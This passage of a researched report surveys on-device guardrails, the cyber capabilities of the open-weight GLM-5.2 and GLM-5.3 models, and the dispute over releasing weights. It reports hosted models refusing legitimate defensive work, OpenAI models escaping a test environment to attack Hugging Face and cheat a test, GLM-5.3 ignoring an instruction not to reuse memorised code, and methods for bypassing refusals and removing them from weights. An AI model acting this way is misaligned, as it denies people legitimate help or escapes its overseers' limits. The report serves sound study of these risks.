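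Memory is even scarcer. *Nexus* (Shekar, Krishnan and Jain, 2026), published in November, describes a system that chooses and installs a model suited to each device. On a phone with 8 GB of memory and other apps open, the system blocked a model that needed about 2.5 GB from loading. A guard model with a billion parameters takes 0.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, a fifth as much. Heat is also a constraint. In one test with the same settings and prompts, the phone's writing speed fell from 26.0 to 15.4 tokens a second after prolonged use, so tests on a cool phone can underestimate delays.

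Nexus's own safety checks protect the device, not the public. Nexus rejects a model if there is a problem with the model's source or licence, if the device's software can't run it, or if it needs too much memory or storage. It also checks that each downloaded file matches the published one exactly. The researchers added these checks after an early experiment with Llama 2 7B left a phone unusable, although they saw this only once. In tests on simulated devices, the model loaded successfully in all 17 combinations of model and device that Nexus had marked as suitable.

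None of these checks covers what the model writes. The file check would catch a copy altered on the way to the phone, but it would pass a model that its publisher had sabotaged. Nexus favours larger models compressed to 3 or 4 bits because they give better answers for the same memory. It doesn't test whether compression has weakened their refusals.

The table compares the four defences that do screen content. The tests used different models, requests and judges, so the rows can't be ranked.

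| Defence | Result on harmful requests | Delay or computation | Extra memory | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | Blocked about 94% | About 135 ms on phones | About 30 MB at 16 bits per weight, calculated from its size | Between 1.6% and 2.9%, on prompts similar to its training data |
| Qualcomm's soft prompt, Llama 3B | Safe replies to one jailbreak rose from 37% to 77% | 9% more computation per token | Less than 1% | 36.1%, up from 27.3% |
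| GUARD-SLM, Llama 2 7B | Known jailbreaks succeeded 0% to 0.74% of the time | 0.43 seconds on data-centre hardware | Not reported | Not reported |
| SAFESHIELD, Qwen3 4B | Blocked 88% | 297 ms on average for harmful requests, longer for harmless ones | Not reported | 10.5%, up from 1.5% |

GUARD-SLM's extra memory may not be negligible, because its classifier has to store examples. Storing 5,000 examples from Llama 2 7B, each made up of 4,096 32-bit numbers, would take about 82 MB.

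None of the four papers reports an attack that adapted to the defence after each failure. Nasr and colleagues used attacks of this kind to break most of the defences they tested.

### Whom these guardrails stop

These defences are most useful to people who want them. A parent may not want a child's tablet to explain how to hurt someone, and a company may not want its customer-service app to write abuse. In both cases, someone other than the user controls the software. An employer that manages its staff's laptops can, much like a hosted provider, set the rules, prevent changes and read SAFESHIELD's log of decisions.

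Planted text is another case where the owner wants protection, but the published tests barely cover it. LiteLMGuard judges whether a model should answer a question, which is a different problem from spotting a hidden instruction in an email. Qualcomm's jailbreak tests left out adversarial prompt injections. SAFESHIELD checks the user's request for injections, but it retrieves documents after that check. If one of them contained planted text, the final comparison might even favour a reply that repeated it. A guardrail on the device could check incoming emails and documents separately, and the owner would have good reason to leave it on.

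An owner who wants harmful answers can remove the guardrail, because the prompt filter and the soft prompt are separate from the model's weights and the model runs without them. Alfarra and colleagues also expect that a strong attacker with access to the model could defeat the soft prompt by targeting it directly. In one of SAFESHIELD's experiments, the input classifier worked as well as before and still recorded its verdicts, but the system ignored them, and the share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

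False alarms also give harmless owners a reason to remove the filter. At SAFESHIELD's false alarm rate of 10.5%, somebody who asks 20 ordinary questions a day would get about two wrongful refusals. The test prompts may have been harder than ordinary questions, but even one refusal a day could persuade a nurse or a crime writer to install a version without the filter. On a hosted service, they would have to accept the refusals or change provider.

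### Locked models

A closed model on a device makes the guardrails harder to remove, because the model's developer also controls the software around it. Simon found that apps can't reach the model directly in Apple's current system. They send requests to a system service, which passes them to the model and its two safety models, one that classifies text and one that handles images. The system log also contains references to a tool that cleans up text and a list of tokens the model must not produce. An app developer who wants fewer refusals can't simply leave these parts out.

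Encrypting the weights would help protect them from someone who copies the file from the device's storage. But practical systems have to decrypt the weights to use them, so both the key and the readable weights must be somewhere in the owner's machine. Protecting the weights therefore also requires protecting the program while it runs.

A locked operating system provides much of that protection. It can block unapproved software and stop one program from reading another's memory. This should keep out nearly all owners, who have neither the skill nor much reason to break in. It may not stop experts, who have often found flaws that let them take control of locked phones. Laptops are usually less restricted. A Mac's owner can turn off some of the system's protection, although Simon chose to leave it on.

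Secure hardware can keep secrets even from the operating system by confining them to an isolated part of the chip. Phones already protect small secrets such as encryption keys this way. Protecting a language model is harder because the isolated area would have to include the memory that holds gigabytes of weights and the processors that use them. If only the decryption key is isolated, an attacker who controls the operating system may still find the decrypted weights in ordinary memory.

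All these locks fail once a single owner extracts the weights and publishes them, and millions of people may own the same device. Other people could then run the model elsewhere without its safety software.

For now there may be little reason to break the locks on Apple's model, because it is poor at code and mathematics, and anyone who wants a model without refusals can download an open one. Locks would matter more if a closed model on a phone could do something dangerous that open models could not. Even then, they would protect only that model, and the maker would have to control every program on the device to stop an owner from running a different one.

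Users already give up some control. Apple no longer lets developers add their own small sets of trained weights to adapt the model, though it still uses such weights for its own features. The safety models take up 0.7 GiB of the system's 2.0 GiB of memory, even for people who would never ask for anything harmful. Owners who get too many false alarms can't retrain the filter, and the developer may not hear about the false alarms because the conversations stay on the device.

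The system is also hard to inspect from outside. Apple hasn't published a model card, a developer's description of a model and its tests, so Simon assembled one from Apple's statements, outside measurements and inference. The log shows that safety checks exist, but it can't show how often they fail. Outsiders can send the system harmful requests and count the refusals, but they can't easily tell whether the main model or a filter refused, or fine-tune the model to find out what it could do without its own refusals or the filters.

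They also can't compare the model with an uncompressed version, so only Apple can fully check its refusals. Refusals most need checking in heavily compressed models like this one, whose weights average about 2 bits each.

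## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: open models that can build cyber exploits, June to October 2026

Apple's on-device model is too weak at coding to help an attacker much. The Chinese company Z.ai released two far more capable open-weight models in 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Both can build exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never allowed. Defenders write exploits too, because a working one proves that a flaw is serious, and their code can be identical to a criminal's.

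### How far GLM-5.2 trailed

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing it about three weeks later. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Across all of CAISI's tests, it was roughly level with GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. On cybersecurity, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier, in February 2026.

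One of the cybersecurity tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can score up to 16 points, for steps ranging from reproducing a crash to running any code. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the available points, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GPT-5.5 40.7%. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders, scored 57.2%.

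The UK's AISI got similar results in its own tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, at every level from novice to expert. On longer simulated attacks, it was nearly seven months behind. One of these attacks takes 32 steps through a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long plan. Nobody was defending the network, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

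AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost an average of $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for hacking help that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreak also tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

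But when CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which are not framed as openly malicious, it worked on them for up to 300 turns and never refused. The refusals seem to depend more on the stated purpose than on the work, and an attacker can leave the purpose out. This is hard to fix through training alone, because a model that refused to build exploits for anyone would be much less useful to defenders. Open models also refused very little in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

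GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI tested the American models with their providers' public safeguards on, including any biology classifiers, but ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented, without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service. The comparison is therefore between whole systems, not just refusal training, but the GLM-5.2 result reflects what someone who downloads the model would get. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail, not correctness.

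GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none of the attacks worked. CAISI then used an automated system to search repeatedly for better ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

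CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against both hijacking and jailbreaks. Only the resistance to hijacking is likely to last once people download the model, because they benefit from that protection. Users who want their copy to stop refusing can alter its weights. CAISI didn't test altered copies, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

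### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. The company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would spend two weeks testing and strengthening the safeguards before releasing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

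Z.ai's own test results were a good reason for caution. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Mythos 5, the restricted model Anthropic had released in June, scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was considerably worse at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Another test counted how many attack-development tasks each model could finish. In two hours, Mythos 5 finished 181 and GLM-5.3 finished 105. In six hours, the totals were 247 and 130. GLM-5.3 therefore completed 25 more tasks in the extra four hours and Mythos 5 completed 66 more, which suggests that Mythos 5 used the time better.

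During the delay, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3. KrASIA reported that Z.ai would initially limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to partners and verified users, under a "trusted access" programme. An article carried by traeai said Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities. Defenders could therefore start using the model before attackers had the weights.

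Reports differ on the release date, mostly because "release" can refer to the announcement or to the publication of the weights. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, dates the launch to 14 August and says that Z.ai held the weights for two weeks afterwards. AsiaOne (2026), in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, reports that Z.ai launched the model in August after a two-week delay. Both accounts fit an announcement on 14 August and public weights around the end of the month.

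Vonk reports that altered versions appeared online within days. The two-week delay gave Z.ai's partners a short head start, but any refusals the company strengthened during it were in a file that anyone could now change. The trusted-access programme also stopped mattering for anyone with the hardware to run the model.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the two models were equally good and the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

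In a second test, models had to take full control of the execution of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 didn't succeed on any. Anthropic interpreted this as GLM-5.3 crossing a threshold, but four successes are weak evidence for that.

The most worrying result came from a less formal test, in which an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. One session can't show how often the model would succeed, and an expert had chosen the target and guided the work. But because the flaws were new, the test is better evidence that the model can find weaknesses than a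 benchmark of known flaws would be.

The headline *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) is accurate if "Mythos" means Mythos Preview. By September Anthropic also had Mythos 5, which was much better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits in Z.ai's own tests.

### Three ways past the refusals

GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tried three kinds of bypass in a simulated setting, running each variant 50 times.

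| Bypass | GLM-5.3 complied | Can a hosted service rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Cover story | 64% | No, though its provider can train the model to resist it and watch for repeated attempts |
| Control of the model's output | 92% | Yes, by not offering users that control |
| Altered weights | 100% | Yes, by keeping the weights private |

Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Claude refused under the cover story, which is evidence of better refusals or filters. The other two bypasses are impossible through Anthropic's API, so their failure shows only that Anthropic controls the servers. Z.ai could block the same two bypasses on its own hosted service, but anyone who runs the public weights can use them.

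Anthropic also measured the cost of removing the refusals, which took about 2,200 GPU hours (hours of use of one data-centre processor) and roughly $4,400, at $2 an hour. The company estimates that a team experienced in this work would need closer to 600 hours, or $1,200 at the same price. With eight processors running at once, 600 GPU hours would take just over three days.

Before the change, GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused 2% to 12% of them, so the removal was incomplete, even though the altered model complied every time in the simulated setting. Its score on science questions didn't fall.

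These costs are much higher than the $5 or less that Arditi and colleagues spent on computing to alter a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024. GLM-5.3 is about ten times as large, but that can't explain the whole difference. Anthropic's total may include failed attempts, since the company expects a practised team to need far less time. Newer models may also be harder to alter. Still, $1,200 is a small expense for a criminal group.

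Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings, because it sells access to its models, keeps their weights private, and competes with the much cheaper GLM-5.3. Vonk also points out that the analysis ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Anthropic described the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" and, according to Vonk, didn't mention Z.ai's two-week delay. The two companies may not disagree about the facts, since Z.ai could have spent those two weeks improving refusals that Anthropic then removed with little effort.

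Other testers have also evaluated the model's abilities, so the evidence for them depends less on Anthropic. Anthropic's figures on the cost of removing refusals have less independent support, although the altered copies online show that other people could remove them too.

### One benchmark, four scores

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published one on 30 October. Both used ExploitBench, as Z.ai and Anthropic had, but the four scores for the same model range from 12% to 61%.

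| Tester | What counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits, as a share of all attempts | 12.2% | Mythos Preview, 13.7% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Points earned, one attempt per flaw | 52.1% | Opus 4.8, 32.6% |
| Z.ai | Points earned | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| CAISI | Points earned, best of three attempts per flaw | 61.1% | Best American model, 100% |

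Much of the difference comes from partial credit. A model that gets halfway to a working exploit on every flaw would score 50% on points and zero on complete exploits. In the Japanese results, GLM-5.3 could run arbitrary code on seven of the 41 flaws, or 17%. As a rough check, Anthropic's rate of 12.2% would give five, and a difference of two could easily be chance.

Taking the best of three attempts raises scores further. If every attempt had an independent 12.2% chance of producing a complete exploit, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be about 32%. The real increase would be smaller, because some flaws are easy and others nearly impossible, and more attempts help little with either. A best-of-three score is closer to what an attacker running the model privately could achieve. However, partial credit can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a partial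 exploit may be useless.

Japan's institute also found that the test software can matter more than the scoring rule. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. On 32 of the 41 flaws, GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work for grading. After the institute changed how its software handled the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points, while GLM-5.2's rose to only 3.37.

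Without that second look, a government institute could have reported that Z.ai's new model was worse at hacking than the old one. At the start of October, the same institute had reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. Its GLM-5.3 results changed that assessment within four weeks. The institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't mean a model lacks it, since attackers can give an open-weight model whatever tools and information they like.

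The scores may also overstate what the models could do in a real attack. ExploitBench runs V8 without the other protections in a real browser, such as the sandbox that confines harmful code. Taking control of V8 doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the computer. Because the flaws are already known, a model may also have seen explanations of them, or even exploits, during training.

### Four months behind, or six to seven

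CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the leading American models on a combined measure. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before the GLM-5.3 weights became public, and American companies had improved their models since then.

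The four-month gap meant a large difference in ability. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% in CAISI's tests and the best American model scored 44.4%. When the leading models improve this quickly, a model only a few months behind can fail most of the tasks they can do.

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch's index of cybersecurity ability but matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two organisations combine different tests, so there's little reason to expect their estimates to match exactly.

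CAISI and Anthropic both tested the American models with safeguards switched off, which is the right way to compare what the models can do, but the public can't use the American models in that form. GLM-5.3 may already be the better tool for a criminal without vetted access, because it can be made to comply, while a stronger hosted model may block the work.

### Irregular's simulated attacks

An attack involves more than building an exploit, so in October the AI security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks in 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke into one application, used it to reach services inside the network, coordinated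 its work across several machines, and repaired its scripts when they failed.

AsiaOne reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The scenarios weren't identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest Astra was considerably better. Completing a scenario "at least once" is also weak evidence of reliability. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten might still be useful to a patient attacker, but each failure in a defended network could raise an alarm.

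Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3, without altering its weights, and the model didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks. CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2 didn't refuse exploit development. An attacker who describes the work as a technical exercise may therefore not need to spend the $1,200 to remove the refusals.

Irregular also added flaws to open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and examined how it reached its answers. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized during training. A model that has memorized the original code can presumably identify what the testers changed without working out why the change is dangerous. The memorized code sometimes provided an early clue and sometimes only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Irregular had seen closed models do this as well.

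For its CyberGym tests, Z.ai removed the record of past code changes and allowed only the connections needed to install tools, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. These restrictions stop a model from looking up the answer during the test, but it could still remember the answer. Some of GLM-5.3's benchmark scores may therefore overstate its ability to find new flaws, though memory alone can't account for the unknown flaws it found in Anthropic's browser test.

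In another test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to get the right answers. A company with a legitimate use for GLM-5.3 as an agent has to write its own rules for what the agent may touch, and a model that ignores one rule to complete a task may ignore those too. Irregular advises companies to test how well the model follows restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy. AsiaOne reported that Z.ai didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

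### The hardware and the Flash version

The full GLM-5.3 has roughly 743 billion parameters, about the same as GLM-5.2, and is too large to run on a laptop. According to Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, the standard 8-bit version fits on eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors and an unofficial 4-bit version fits on four. Very long conversations require another 80 to 160 GB of memory.

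Few people own such machines, but anyone can rent them. Anthropic's figures imply a price of $2 per processor-hour, so renting eight processors would cost $16 an hour, or $384 a day. Japan's institute estimated the usage fees for running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench flaws at about $679, or $16.57 per flaw.

Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. In one of Anthropic's sessions, it turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. Starting from a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but the run shows that the ability to build exploits isn't confined to the largest model.

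Accounts of the model's size are less clear. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a 320-billion-parameter model with an MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on users. That doesn't match the full model's size, but the figure may refer to Flash, which noze reports has a plain MIT licence. If so, Flash would need 160 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, too much for a 128 GB laptop. Compressed to 2.3 bits per weight, as DeepSeek V4 Flash has been, it would need about 92 GB and could fit.

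Flash might lose some of the skills that make it dangerous when it is compressed that heavily, much as Bonsai's phone version got worse at using tools. So a test of the full-size Flash can't show whether a laptop owner could get the compressed version to build the same exploits.

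## The dispute over releasing weights, 2023 to 2026

Developers, governments and researchers have argued about publishing model weights since the first Llama leaked in 2023. For most of that time they argued about future risks, because no open model was good enough to help an attacker much. By the end of 2026 they had real attacks to examine, though few clearly involved a model running on the attacker's own hardware.

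### Attacks that used open models

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that used a language model to write the commands it ran on infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments consider part of Russian military intelligence. The malware used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder over the internet through Hugging Face, a company that distributes and hosts open models. Hugging Face could have blocked those requests, which would not have been possible if the hackers had run the model on their own hardware.

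A month later the security company ESET described the clearest early example of malware built around a local model, ransomware that used a copy of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model. ESET hadn't seen it in any attack, and researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own laboratory prototype.

The security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups active between May and August, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises WIRED's report on the findings. One group compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care, and another broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia. The other two were less skilled and relied on basic public tools, but also got into several targets, including Indonesian government sites.

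All four groups mostly used Claude, a closed model, along with versions of DeepSeek's open-weight models. They often got past refusals by presenting the work as authorised security testing, and they switched between models to exploit differences in their guardrails. One group tried to delete the instruction about authorised testing from the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude runs on servers, but Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so even a hosted service can have a guardrail that users can try to remove.

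A larger campaign came to light at the end of October. CrowdStrike attributes it to Vapor Panda, a group it links to China. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) says the campaign targeted more than 200 organisations. The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that coordinates several AI agents to test a network's security. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" as the models. CrowdStrike reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely one at a third, and a breach of an interior ministry in the Middle East. No government or victim had publicly confirmed this by early November.

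These cases show that criminals and a suspected state group used open-weight models, but they don't establish that anyone ran one locally. DeepSeek sells access to its models on its own servers, and other firms host them. One of the four groups used "DeepSeek Chat", a name that suggests the hosted service. An attacker who uses a hosted copy of an open model still leaves records with the host.

Attackers can also use a model on someone else's hardware. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models their owners have left exposed to the internet, then uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The attacker pays nothing for the computing, and the activity appears to come from the owner.

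### Has anyone attacked with GLM-5.3?

On 6 October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little public sign that much had changed. Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Lambert also said most documented attacks had used closed rather than open models.

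The observation appears to have held until early December. The campaigns that came to light after Lambert's post involved Claude, DeepSeek and the commercial model that CrowdStrike did not name. October did bring a wave of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier post but admitted being nervous about it.

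The absence of attributed attacks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. They see commands arriving on a network, and different models can send the same commands. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could not identify the model from the traces and suggested that the attacker had used either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, as OpenAI's own models had broken in during a test.

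Investigators usually learn which model an attacker used from the attacker's mistakes or from the model's provider. CrowdStrike could study the four groups because all of them had left their servers publicly accessible. Cisco's Talos team collected prompt logs from attackers' own computers, but *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) uses them to study cloud-based AI accessed through programs such as Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own records for misuse, but no provider has such records for a model running in a criminal's warehouse. Closed models would therefore make up most documented cases even if attackers used open ones just as often.

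If investigators could name the model in one AI-run attack in ten, there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3 had been publicly linked to it.

Lambert also checked early. CrowdStrike's findings on the four groups appeared in late October, two to five months after the attacks. With the same delay, attacks that began in September might not become public until February. The groups also mostly used older models, and one relied on Claude Opus 4.5, which had been out for at least six months. But CrowdStrike published its account of Vapor Panda less than two weeks after the activity it describes began, so the lack of reports of attacks using GLM-5.3 is still some evidence that there were none.

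### When hosted models refuse to help defenders

The intrusion at Hugging Face has become the main example in the argument for open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The agent took thousands of actions, and the company wanted AI to help reconstruct them from a log of more than 17,000 events.

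Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours what it estimates would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left its systems during this work.

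OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the attack had come from one of its model evaluations. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) explains that the models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, and OpenAI had turned off their safeguards to measure what they could do. OpenAI later brought in CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the incident, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

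Andrew Ng, who co-founded the online education company Coursera, had a similar experience with two hosted models. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes asking for a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent that Ng and a colleague had released. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped possible attacks well and then stopped. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to hand the work to a less capable model. Ng's team finished the review with the open models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

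Both stories are good evidence that guardrails on hosted models can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence of how well open models do defensive work. Ng reports that the review gave the team confidence in its software, but doesn't say how many flaws the open models found or missed. Hugging Face needed a competent model that would read the log, and a Claude model might have done it better if the filter had allowed the request.

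A provider could fix much of this by vetting security teams in advance, but that wouldn't help a company that first discovers during an intrusion that it needs access, and it wouldn't keep the credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises having a capable local model ready before an attack, and says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. The company has an interest in the matter because its business is distributing open models. It also had the hardware to run GLM-5.2, which most small companies would have to rent.

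### The argument for withholding or delaying

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026 because it expected other developers to reach the same level soon. Delaying wider release gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

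Another argument for delay is that a developer can reverse it, unlike a release. If Z.ai had waited three months and the danger had turned out to be small, its users would have gone without a useful model for that time, but nobody can recall the released copies if the danger turns out to be large. Waiting is therefore the better choice as long as serious harm is reasonably likely. Z.ai accepted part of this reasoning when it held back the weights for two weeks.

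Critics reply that one company's restraint achieves little if a competitor publishes something similar a few months later. They also object to who gets access in the meantime. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just the customers that a few closed-model companies select. Much of the world's software depends on code maintained by volunteers, who are less likely than banks to be on a list of trusted partners.

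Ng makes a harsher charge in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), that some work on AI safety now aims to stoke fear and win rules that shut out competitors. Uren cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Anthropic and OpenAI would clearly gain from such a ban. But Ng was promoting an open-source product. He credits a statement by Jensen Huang with rallying support for open models, and Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips those models run on. These financial interests are a reason to check the claims on both sides, but they don't show which claims are wrong.

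### The argument for open release

Supporters of open release usually ask about marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and older open ones. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, argued that a claim of danger should specify the threat, the existing risk and defences, and how much risk the open model adds. It found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out part of this comparison.

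Lambert applies the same test to Mythos Preview. Lambert argues that if its weights had leaked in April, there would have been more cyberattacks, but the world would have been "more or less fine", because existing trouble would have accelerated without a sudden change. An exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it with Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and then profit from the files. According to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, the hackers in the four groups' attacks used no new exploits and instead went after common, preventable security failures at greater speed.

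The second part of the argument is that concentrated control is itself dangerous. The June 2026 directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone, including people using it for defence. A hospital that relies on a hosted model depends on the judgement of its provider and its provider's government. Ng also argues that openness exposes technology to scrutiny and makes it safer. On this view, society should focus on how people use models, much as it does with hammers, although Ng accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests.

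The hammer comparison is weak for a model that can work on its own for hours. Holding people responsible for how they use a model also requires finding out what they did, which is much harder when the model runs on their own machine. The marginal-risk test can miss the large total risk from a series of releases that each add only a little, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they tested gpt-oss-120b. Open models also don't entirely remove dependence on a few companies. People can keep the copies they have, but only a handful of developers can afford to train new models, and any of them may stop releasing weights.

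### The argument for hardening defences

The security researcher Joshua Saxe agrees with Anthropic that capable open models are dangerous, but wants wider access to the best closed models. In June 2026, while Anthropic's models were offline, he argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used a leading model had previously risked exposing their methods and targets through the provider's records. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, he wrote, because a group could fine-tune away its refusals and run it privately on eight data-centre processors.

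Saxe doesn't think anyone can reverse this, and expects criminals to start selling access to such models as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. On this view, the sensible response is to get the best models to defenders as fast as possible, even if some attackers get access too. A hosted model at least has a team watching for misuse. Saxe considered it perverse to shut down the monitored model because it could find flaws while an unmonitored one was spreading freely.

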